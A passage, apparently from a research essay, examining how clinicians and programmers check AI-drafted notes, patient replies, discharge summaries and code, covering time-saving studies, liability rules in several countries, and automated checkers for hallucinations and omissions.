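Results from colonoscopy are more encouraging. The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while they had the AI and did no worse after it was removed than before they had used it, though three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but it included only six doctors. However, a marker on the screen can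 give trainees immediate feedback on their own search by showing them a polyp they have just overlooked, whereas a draft note gives them the finished answer before they have tried, unless they write their own version first.

Some teachers already limit scribes for this reason. Peter Schilling, an orthopedic surgeon at Dartmouth, told AAOS Now that he rarely lets residents use one, though this is his own practice and not a rule of the training program. According to Chen and colleagues, the team behind a pilot in the Johns Hopkins internal medicine residency wants residents to show that they can write a good note before they get a scribe. Shafazand and colleagues, whose listed affiliations include the scribe vendor Suki, propose that medical students write notes unaided by default and see AI drafts only for comparison, once they are competent. They also want students and residents to write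 their assessment and plan before they see any draft. The effect of these recommendations on learning is still untested.

Writing the assessment first seems the most promising of them. Trainees still write the part of the note in which they practice reasoning, and the software types the history. But this approach saves less time, so busy residents will be tempted to skip it.

Keeping scribes away from trainees altogether also has a drawback. *From authoring to editing* (2026) argues that reviewing AI notes is a separate skill, which medical schools could teach but mostly do not. Residents who never use a scribe in training would have to learn it after they qualify, when no supervisor reads the notes they sign.

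## Other AI drafts that need human approval

Physicians also approve AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries and replies to patients, and programmers approve AI-written code. Studies of this work can show whether small time savings and a larger sense of relief are limited to visit notes, and why some drafts take more effort to check than others.

### Replies to patients' messages

Patients can write to their doctors through the electronic health record, and since 2023 Epic's software has been able to draft the reply. The physician sees the message and the draft together, then clicks to start from the draft or from a blank reply. Researchers count the time before that click as reading time, which can include reading the draft, and the time after it as writing time.

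Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, tested AI-drafted replies to patients at the University of California, San Diego, in the summer of 2023. They gave the tool to 25 randomly chosen volunteers at once and to 27 others three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not have it. Across 10,679 replies, reading time rose by 21.8% with the tool (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. Some drafts needed a new answer as well as new wording. When a patient wrote about elbow pain, the draft mentioned possibly needing an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence and explained that without an injury an X-ray was unlikely to show much.

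*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in reading, writing or total time among 162 Stanford clinicians over five weeks that same summer. Yet among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, average task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. These drops are large given that the average clinician in the pilot started from a draft fewer than nine times in the five weeks. The pilot had no control group, so expectation may explain much of the improvement.

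Both studies tested 2023 software, but later results are similar. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital between March and June 2024. The table gives median times, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the total.

| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total | Words sent |
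|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| From the draft, with at least a 10% word match | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |
| From the draft, with less than a 10% match | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |

Clinicians who made real use of a draft spent 14 seconds less on writing and 19 seconds more on reading, a small example of Bainbridge's first prediction. The typical draft in this group had 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, leaving about six of the extra 19 seconds for any checking. Clinicians did send longer replies in the same total time, which some patients may appreciate. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians chose when to use a draft, and some who started from a blank reply had probably glanced at the draft and rejected it.

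Unused drafts can also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York for ten months. Staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time, and the median reply then took 331 seconds instead of 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If the 19.4% refers to replies, staff answered about 20 of every 100 messages and used a draft for about four. At 24 seconds each, those four drafts saved about 96 seconds, which staff would lose if they spent just one second on each of the other 96 drafts. Reading those drafts would take much longer. The researchers estimated that reading a message and its draft takes 2.35 times as long as reading the message alone,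 as quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians rarely used the drafts, nearly always edited the ones they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, clinicians graded 157 AI replies and 157 replies from the care team. They judged the AI replies more empathetic but more often unusable or in need of major editing.

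Better models may help less than expected. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies, sentence by sentence, and estimated that the best models would reduce a clinician's editing by 25% to 26%. They also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would reduce editing by only 24%. The models are no longer current, but newer ones will not eliminate disagreement between clinicians. A model that learns an individual physician's habits could do better. The estimates may also be too low, because a physician can accept a sensible reply that differs from the one they would have written.

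Some drafts left out questions that the patient needed to be asked. In Seegmiller's data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested a change in diet, which the physician replaced with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guessed that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the text. He thought that editing 75% might take longer than writing the reply from scratch. The researchers have not yet timed any editing.

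### Hospital discharge summaries

An AI draft could save more time on a discharge summary than on a short message. April Liang, a Stanford physician who treats inpatients, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a pilot she worked on with François Grolleau and colleagues. For ten weeks from August 2025, an AI tool sent 11 hospital physicians a new draft for each of their patients every morning. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the tool checked its drafts for hallucinations and linked every statement to its source note.

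Physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. They rated 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 and thought one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had finished the nine-day treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated problem. Two independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk. Serious errors seem to have been rare but, as in the UC Davis pilot of visit notes, physicians could report only what they noticed. They also mostly rated drafts they had used, and may have discarded worse ones without comment.

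Physicians thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record's logs showed a saving of about three minutes at best, which was not statistically significant. Only seven physicians had earlier times for comparison, so the pilot could have missed a real saving. Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale. As with AI scribes, the work felt lighter than the measured time savings would explain, and the researchers think that revising a draft takes less mental effort than starting from nothing. However, TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that burnout rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey and that cognitive load rose for three. The pilot had no control group.

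Liang found the drafts most useful for patients with long, complicated stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned an anemia that she "wasn't fully aware of" and might otherwise have left out, though the patient's family doctor needed to know about it. But a physician who has just met a patient also cannot recognize a false statement from memory, which puts her closer to the position of Bainbridge's operator than a physician signing a visit note is. The links let her check a statement against its source, but they don't reveal omissions. Some drafts left out events that happened after they were generated overnight, or test results stored outside the notes.

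Physicians in the experiment by Small and colleagues edited AI summaries less than summaries that physicians had written, but a draft that needs little editing can still take time to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the text in 24 AI reports but did not report saving significant time. The paper's explanation is that physicians cannot delegate their responsibility for the report, so they have to verify all of it even when the draft is accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, which had only eight survey respondents, one clinician who used AI summaries of patients' records said that "proofing" was a step they had not needed when they wrote their own. Another said that the whole task took about as long as before,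 or slightly less.

A recent trial in Wales found far larger savings. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70% in Welsh* (2026) reports that staff at the Cardiff and Vale health board spent 70% less time writing clinic letters with a tool that drafts from clinical conversations. Critical care clinicians spent 54% less time on discharge letters. The trial was small, and the overall gain depends on whether "writing" includes checking the draft. The Toronto simulation of AI scribes found a similar reduction, but it didn't count time spent reading the draft.

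### Code that programmers approve

In software development, AI can greatly increase the amount of work that people have to approve. Programmers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and AI had written about 90% of them. The share of changes that undid an earlier change, a common sign that something went wrong, did not rise.

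AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He et al.'s main estimate, which accounts for company-wide trends, is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. That is still a much larger gain than any trial of AI scribes has found.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which, given the growth in volume, implies that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Software took over much of the reviewing, with automated review rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved twice as many without comment, and those approvals are as hard to interpret as clinical notes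 signed without edits.

The stable rate of reversals is encouraging but limited evidence of quality. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and He and colleagues point out that the measure misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer, though they went through no more rounds of review. A larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The two results conflict on rounds, but neither is evidence that AI code is quicker to review.

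*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Each release therefore took more than twice as many code changes. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Review is one plausible bottleneck, but people also have to decide what to build and whether it is ready.

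Physicians who sign notes face less of this problem, because a scribe produces one note per visit and the number of visits rises only slightly. Draft messages are more like code, because the software can produce drafts that nobody needs.

### What makes a draft cheap to check

How much effort checking takes depends partly on whether the reviewer already knows what the draft should contain. A physician normally decides on a diagnosis and plan before the scribe drafts the note, so checking that part means comparing the text with a decision already made. A draft reply to a patient arrives before the physician has decided what to answer. The physician then has to work out the answer and also judge the draft, much like Ephrath's operators with their computer aid. A physician who doesn't work out the answer independently saves time but may adopt the draft's mistake, as many did when Biro and colleagues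 planted errors in draft replies. This difference may explain why scribes usually save a little time and draft replies mostly do not.

A source helps physicians check a draft when they don't remember the details, but only if they can look things up quickly. The Stanford tool linked each sentence of its draft to a note, but a physician who doubts a line in an AI-drafted visit note may have no recording to replay.

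Automatic tests reduce the work of checking even further, because they do not depend on anyone's attention. A programmer can run hundreds of them after each change and see which ones fail. They cover only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass and still do the wrong thing. Software can flag an unusual dose in a visit note, but it cannot check whether the physician pressed on the patient's shoulder.

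Finally, a reviewer can safely check less when mistakes are found quickly and are easy to undo. A faulty program may crash within minutes, and the team can restore the old version. Reviewers also learn from quick feedback where to look next time. A patient who gets a puzzling reply may write back the same day, but one who gets plausible but wrong advice may follow it.

| What affects the cost | Replies to patients | Discharge summaries | Code | Visit notes |
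|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer already know the truth? | Partly, but still has to decide on an answer | Often only for part of the stay | The developer usually knows what the code should do; a colleague may not | Mostly, if review follows soon after the visit |
| Is there a source to consult? | The message and the record | The notes from the stay | The code and its earlier versions | The record for older facts; often nothing for what people said |
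| Can a test run automatically? | Hardly | For whether the notes support a statement | Yes, for much of what the code does | For some doses and contradictions, but not for silent findings |
| How soon does a mistake show? | Within days if the patient writes back | Often at the next appointment | Often within minutes, though some faults take months | Often weeks later, or never |

Visit notes do well on the first of these and poorly on the others. Even with that advantage, checking can take a while. *For the Record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other health care, notes that researchers rarely measure the effort of editing and cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The advantage also fades within hours. By evening, a physician may know little more about some of the day's visits than Liang knew about a patient she had just met,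 though Liang could at least open the notes from the patient's stay.

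## Who answers for the signed note

The software company in the study of 802 developers let a growing share of code changes through without human review. A health system cannot openly let clinical notes through the same way. A physician who signs a note adopts every statement in it, including any they never read, and is still responsible for checking it when that takes longer than expected.

Billing auditors and courts treat the signed note as the physician's own account. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, calls the signer the "author of record" and the AI scribe a drafting tool that shares none of the legal risk. Bala works in medical billing and cites no insurer's rule or court ruling for this, but official guidance in Australia and England also leaves the clinician responsible for checking the note.

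### Rules in Texas, Australia and England

Texas has made review a legal duty. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they act within the scope of their license, no other law forbids the use, and they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Civil penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and after three violations a regulator can suspend or revoke a license.

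Sources disagree on whether this covers a scribe that only writes up the visit. Medical Economics reports that some health care attorneys think it reaches any note produced with AI. The words "all records" support that reading, but they appear in a list of conditions for diagnostic use. Read literally, those conditions do not apply to a physician who never uses AI to diagnose. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, describes the law as covering AI "in a diagnostic capacity". Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, from the Texas Medical Association, also ties the duty to diagnostic use.

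The bill's history mostly favors the narrow reading. The version introduced in the Texas Legislature covered AI for "diagnostic or other purposes", and legislators later removed "or other". However, the legislature's *Bill Analysis* still contains the old phrase, which gives the broad reading some support.

Legislators also softened the duty to review. The first version required practitioners to review AI output "to ensure the accuracy of the information" before entering it in the record. The final version requires a review that meets medical records standards. A physician who reads a draft properly and still misses a wrong dose may therefore have complied with the law.

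Notes and diagnosis are hard to separate in practice, because many scribes draft an assessment and plan. If the software adds a likely diagnosis that the physician never mentioned, even the narrow reading could cover the note. The dispute matters most for penalties and for what physicians must tell patients, and less for accuracy, because a physician who signs a note attests to its accuracy under either reading.

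Australia's guidance is clearer about notes. *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, states that responsibility for the accuracy of an AI summary "remains with the clinician". It says clinicians should review every summary for bias, hallucinations, missing information and excessive shortening, ideally as soon as the visit ends. They should also report near misses and label records that AI helped to create.

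The commission warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete. Its main remedy is careful review, which automation bias weakens. It also asks clinicians to note where the scribe does well or badly and to discuss this with colleagues, which could provide some of the feedback that signers usually lack.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is mainly for the managers who introduce the software. They must ensure that users review and approve drafts before anyone acts on them. They must also appoint a clinical safety officer, audit notes and collect performance data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England, too, lists automation bias among the risks, a problem that Bainbridge's argument predicts.

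NHS England also warns that a hospital or practice may be liable for claims, because its duty of care to patients is "non-delegable", meaning it cannot pass the duty on to a software supplier. According to SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees that advises GP practices, a 2025 NHS England notice put liability for scribes that do not meet NHS standards on the organization or the individual clinician.

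### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 stories from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several patients had noticed errors that a professional had missed. One, who worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and pointed it out. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo.

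Healthwatch England published these findings in July, and they made the news at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026) describes further cases in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One scribe dropped "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

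A few dozen stories from people who chose to share them show that errors get past review in ordinary care, but they cannot show how common such errors are. Healthwatch England acknowledges that it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do. Patients cannot reliably catch the errors either, since they may notice a drug they have never taken but not a missing examination finding.

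In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text. Healthwatch wants regulators to spell out clinicians' duty to check and how to do it. The Australian commission's guidance lists the kinds of error to look for, but neither it nor NHS England's guidance specifies how long a review should take or whether a physician should look up every dose.

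### Whether a scribe is a medical device

If the law treats a scribe as a medical device, its manufacturer has to meet safety rules before a physician sees a draft. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025) reports that AI transcription tools are not regulated devices in the United States, so other parties have to make sure they are safe. Australia's regulator generally does not regulate scribes either, though one that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned to the patient might count as a medical device.

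Sources conflict on whether Britain treats AI scribes as medical devices. Stanciuc reports that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has not classified them as such. NHS England, in a passage it developed with the MHRA, says that software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a device, but software that summarizes with generative AI probably is. It requires suppliers on its national registry to hold at least Class 1 registration, the lowest risk class. The lawyer Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, describes the MHRA's position as NHS England does. The GP magazine Pulse (2026) reports that scribes tend to count as lower-risk devices because they do not make autonomous decisions.

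NHS England's account is probably the better guide to the rules, but Stanciuc's concern about oversight is reasonable. Manufacturers of most Class 1 devices declare for themselves that their products comply. NHS England's registry also relies on self-certification, with only preliminary checks that suppliers' submissions are complete. A clinic may therefore use a registered scribe whose notes no outside body has tested.

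The rules may soon change. In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Stricter testing could mean fewer errors in drafts, but physicians would still have to check each draft because NHS England requires review as well as registration.

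### What a signature proves

A signature identifies the person responsible for a note, but it is poor evidence that they read it. At UCSF, no technical mechanism confirms reading, so a physician can sign read and unread notes in the same way. If physicians read 80% of their drafts and signed all of them, they would have read 80% of the signed notes, so a signature would add no information about whether a note had been read. It would be informative only if physicians often refused to sign notes they had not read.

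A physician can approve several hundred words with one click, so a signature is weaker evidence of review than the logs kept by Bainbridge's operators. The operators could write down readings without noticing them, but they had to look at each instrument to copy its number, and a supervisor could compare the log with the instruments.

One response is to require doctors to state more explicitly that they have reviewed the draft. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. It found that doctors had guidelines for reviewing drafts but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so, and it recommended that vendors make this confirmation compulsory.

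A compulsory confirmation would remind physicians of their duty to review the note and make that duty harder to deny later. But confirming can become as automatic as signing. A physician who clicks "I have reviewed this note" without reading it adds a false statement to any errors in the draft, which could be worse for the physician in a lawsuit than a signature alone.

Edits and time logs are somewhat better evidence. An edit shows that someone opened the draft, though not that they read the line with the error. A time log may support a physician who spent two minutes on a note, but would look bad for one who signed 15 in a minute. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organizations to record how clinicians considered AI output and which version of a tool they used.

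If the hospital keeps the signed note but not the AI's original draft, nobody can show later whether a false line came from the software or the physician. If the recording is gone as well, a patient who disputes the note has only their own memory as evidence against it.

### Negligence claims over AI notes

In guidance published in September 2026, NHS Resolution wrote that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. NHS England likewise calls liability "largely uncharted". Neither cites a court case or disciplinary decision that depended on a clinician signing an AI note without reading it. Such cases may exist, because many claims are settled privately and the harm from a wrong note can take years to appear.

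English courts would probably start from two older judgments, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, but *Bolitho* allows a court to reject that opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis. A doctor who signed a harmful note unread might argue that many colleagues do the same. That defense looks weak when doctors have official guidance to review every draft. The outcome is harder to predict for a doctor who read the note carefully and missed a plausible but wrong dose.

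NHS Resolution expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, followed guidance and training, or disregarded the tool's known limitations. Official warnings about automation bias could count against physicians by making it harder to argue that a lapse in attention was unforeseeable. They could also count against a hospital that knew about the problem and left no time for review.

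In England, NHS Resolution considers patients far more likely to bring a claim against the NHS organization that treated them than against the software's developer. The signing doctor may therefore have to answer to a professional regulator while the organization's indemnity scheme pays the patient.

### Should vendors and hospitals share liability?

One argument for leaving responsibility with the physician is that only the physician knows what happened in the examination. A vendor cannot tell from a recording whether the physician tested the strength of a painful shoulder. Having one responsible person also gives patients someone to question and makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked the note. And physicians can discard a draft and write the note themselves.

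But physicians do not control how often the software makes mistakes, which product their employer buys or how many patients they see. Even Bala, who puts responsibility firmly on the signer, criticizes schedules based on the assumption that the AI got the note right. If a hospital fills the time saved with extra visits, it benefits from the speed but leaves the physician less time to check the note.

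Ontario's process for approving AI scribes left much of the work of ensuring accuracy to physicians. The province's procurement agency gave all bidders the same two simulated recordings. Of the 20 scribes it approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine made up information. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. A health working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considered the errors manageable provided that procurement was disciplined and people reviewed the notes. The audit found the procurement inadequate, so physicians have to make up for it when they review the notes.

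Medical Protection (2026), which indemnifies doctors, warns that British clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for harm caused by defective AI, because the law does not clearly define AI systems as products. A government-backed legal taskforce thinks product liability would cover AI built into a smart fridge but generally not standalone AI, according to Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*. Medical Protection also complains that AI providers sometimes use contracts to limit or exclude their own responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

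Medical Protection's *Closing the AI Liability Gap* calls for strict liability, under which an injured patient would have to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Medical Protection has a financial interest in this, since it would pay less if vendors paid more. The paper's warning also mainly concerns AI that suggests diagnoses and treatments. A scribe vendor could argue that one wrong line is not a defect, because it sold a drafting tool and told buyers to check every draft.

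Under a compromise, physicians would be responsible for errors that a reasonable reader would catch, and vendors or hospitals would share the cost of the rest. Errors from real and simulated visits show how this might work.

| Error in the draft | What it takes to catch it | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A physical examination during a telephone call | Reading the draft | The physician |
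| "Null" missing from a test result | Comparing the draft with the result | Mostly the physician |
| Half the dose of paracetamol that the clinician gave | Remembering the number of tablets | Open to dispute |
| A symptom that the physician has also forgotten | A recording, or the patient | The vendor or hospital |

Deciding which errors a reasonable reader would miss is difficult. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most physicians missed each of the planted errors. If "reasonable" means what most physicians do, all of those misses would be excusable, including the overlooked diabetic emergency, but almost none would be if it means what a careful physician could do with unlimited time. A fairer standard would be what a careful physician could catch in the time the employer allows, which would also give hospitals a reason to allow enough time.

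Sharing liability with vendors could make physicians less careful if they expect someone else to pay. That risk seems modest, because physicians would still answer for obvious errors and could still face professional discipline. If physicians bear all the liability, vendors have less reason to prevent errors that physicians are bound to miss when reviewing notes.

England already has a partial way to share liability with the supplier of an AI scribe. A patient can claim against the NHS organization, which can then try to recover the money from the supplier if their contract allows it. NHS England and NHS Resolution both advise organizations to settle liability in the contract before they start using a scribe. To recover the money, the organization would have to prove that the software caused the error, which is difficult if it has kept only the signed note.

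## Ways to make the check easier and more reliable

Bainbridge considered several ways to help people supervise automatic equipment, including alarms, displays they can follow, systems that fail obviously, and regular practice at doing the job by hand. She also pointed out how most of them can go wrong. All four have equivalents for clinical notes, though researchers have measured some far better than others.

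### Software that checks the draft

Bainbridge thought that anyone who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". For notes, the alarm is an automated checker that compares a draft with a source and flags whatever does not match.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks text against the patient's existing record. It splits the text into short statements and the record into facts, then retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts for each statement. A language model labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts, and gives a reason. In one AI-written summary, a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The tool found nursing notes recording that the tube was for a procedure, and marked the statement as unsupported.

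The researchers tested the checker on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labeled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct. In the final publication, as cited by Fox and colleagues, the best version of the checker agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). In the 2025 version of the study, individual clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of statements.

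This makes the checker look better than a clinician, but the comparison is skewed in its favor. A majority vote removes individual slips, so it is easier to agree with than a single colleague. Most statements in the AI summaries were also correct, so a checker that approved everything would have scored well. When at least one clinician marked an AI-written sentence as unsupported, the clinicians agreed with one another only about 31% of the time.

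Even so, the study shows why such software is attractive. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels, and each took roughly two and a half minutes per statement. At that pace, one clinician would need over an hour to check a summary of 30 statements against the record.

A checker that relies on the record is less suited to visit notes, because much of what a patient says in a visit is not yet in the record. It also treats the record as true. If the woman with the painful shoulder stopped taking ibuprofen but an earlier note still lists it, the checker will find support for a draft that wrongly says she takes it. The transcript is the better source for checking visit notes.

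### Finding what the draft leaves out

Chung's checker cannot find omissions because it starts from the statements in the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to Fox's audit, tested whether a language model could find them when given the transcript. The researchers used 495 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 293 copies and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

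They tried eight ways of asking the model to judge a note. These differed in whether the model had to look for missing information as well as false statements, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the model rated the flawed copy below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

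In a clinic, there is no correct copy of the note to compare the draft against. The two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of them, but also flagged 32% of the correct notes. Rewording the instructions helped little. When checking for omissions, the model has no specific sentence to look up in the transcript, as it does when checking a false statement.

The researchers got better results by turning the question around. The software first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each one in the note. They tested two versions:

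- The fact-by-fact checker draws up its list without seeing the note, grades how serious it would be to lose each fact, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.
- The single-prompt checker has a model do the listing and checking in one step and score the note out of 10. It flags any note that scores below 10.

The table applies their results to 100 drafts, assuming that 18 omit something, as in the UC Davis pilot.

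| Checker and test notes | Drafts with an omission flagged (of 18) | Other drafts flagged (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact, constructed notes | 4 | 2 |
| Single-prompt, constructed notes | 7 | 5 |
| Fact-by-fact, notes from commercial scribes | 9 | 18 |
| Single-prompt, notes from commercial scribes | 15 | 36 |
| Single-prompt, notes from commercial scribes, threshold reset | 6 | 4 |

The commercial notes came from Fox's audit. Some of the false alarms in those notes were probably real faults that the audit's strict standard had not counted, but a physician would still soon tire of a checker that flagged half of all drafts. Resetting the threshold made the single-prompt checker raise fewer alarms, but it then missed two thirds of the omissions.

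The single-prompt checker costs about 5 cents a note and the fact-by-fact checker 45 cents, but the cheaper one may take more of the physician's time. It flags a note only by giving it a low score, so the physician has to reread the whole note against the transcript. The fact-by-fact checker identifies what is missing, such as an antibiotic allergy, and the physician can confirm that in seconds. It flagged 45 of the 87 commercial notes with a known omission, and in 34 of those it apparently identified the same missing fact as the audit. It is poor at detecting invented statements, so it would have to run alongside a checker for those.

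### Who notices when the alarm fails

Bainbridge's question of who notices a failed alarm is especially hard to answer for notes, because a broken checker and a perfect draft both produce no flag. Even when the checker works, the absence of a flag gives little reassurance. If 18% of drafts omit something, about 14% of the drafts that the fact-by-fact checker passes would still contain an omission, based on its results on constructed notes.

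The checker can also fail together with the scribe. In Fox's audit, one note listed a false aspirin allergy after the recording missed an answer. A checker could notice that the transcript did not support the allergy, but it could not supply the missing answer.

To confirm that the checker still works, a health system could run a few test drafts with known omissions through it every day. If it stopped flagging them, staff would know by evening. This proposal is untested, and good test drafts are hard to make. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

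Making the checker more sensitive can also create too many false alarms. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people. When the fact-by-fact checker also flagged missing facts of moderate importance, it caught 59% of omissions but flagged 36% of correct notes.

Unlike the software, physicians do not seem to have particular trouble catching omissions. In the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, they caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. A software checker and a physician may therefore catch different errors, as long as the physician keeps checking too.

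### Links, confidence marks and shorter drafts

Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make those decisions by a method they can follow, even if another method is more efficient. She also thought operators should not have to switch between displays to make one decision. An AI scribe could meet both conditions by linking each sentence of the draft to the transcript passage it came from and showing the two side by side.

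*Traceable Text* (2024) tested such links between phrases in AI summaries and their sources. Readers answered questions about the text faster and more accurately with the links, particularly when the summary contained hallucinations. The study covered only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question. The questions also gave readers a reason to check the source, but a physician with patients waiting may never click the links.

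A link can also mislead a physician who reads only the linked sentence. For the retracted thumb splint in Fox's audit, the link would lead to the sentence in which the clinician proposed the splint, which appears to support the error. Links also require the clinic to keep the transcript at least until the physician signs.

An omitted detail has no sentence in the draft to link from, but the links could also be used in reverse. Some readers in the study started from the source text and followed the links to the summary. If the screen dimmed the parts of the transcript that the draft had used, the physician could skim the rest for anything important. That could be slow, since most of a ten-minute conversation does not belong in a note, and the idea needs a trial.

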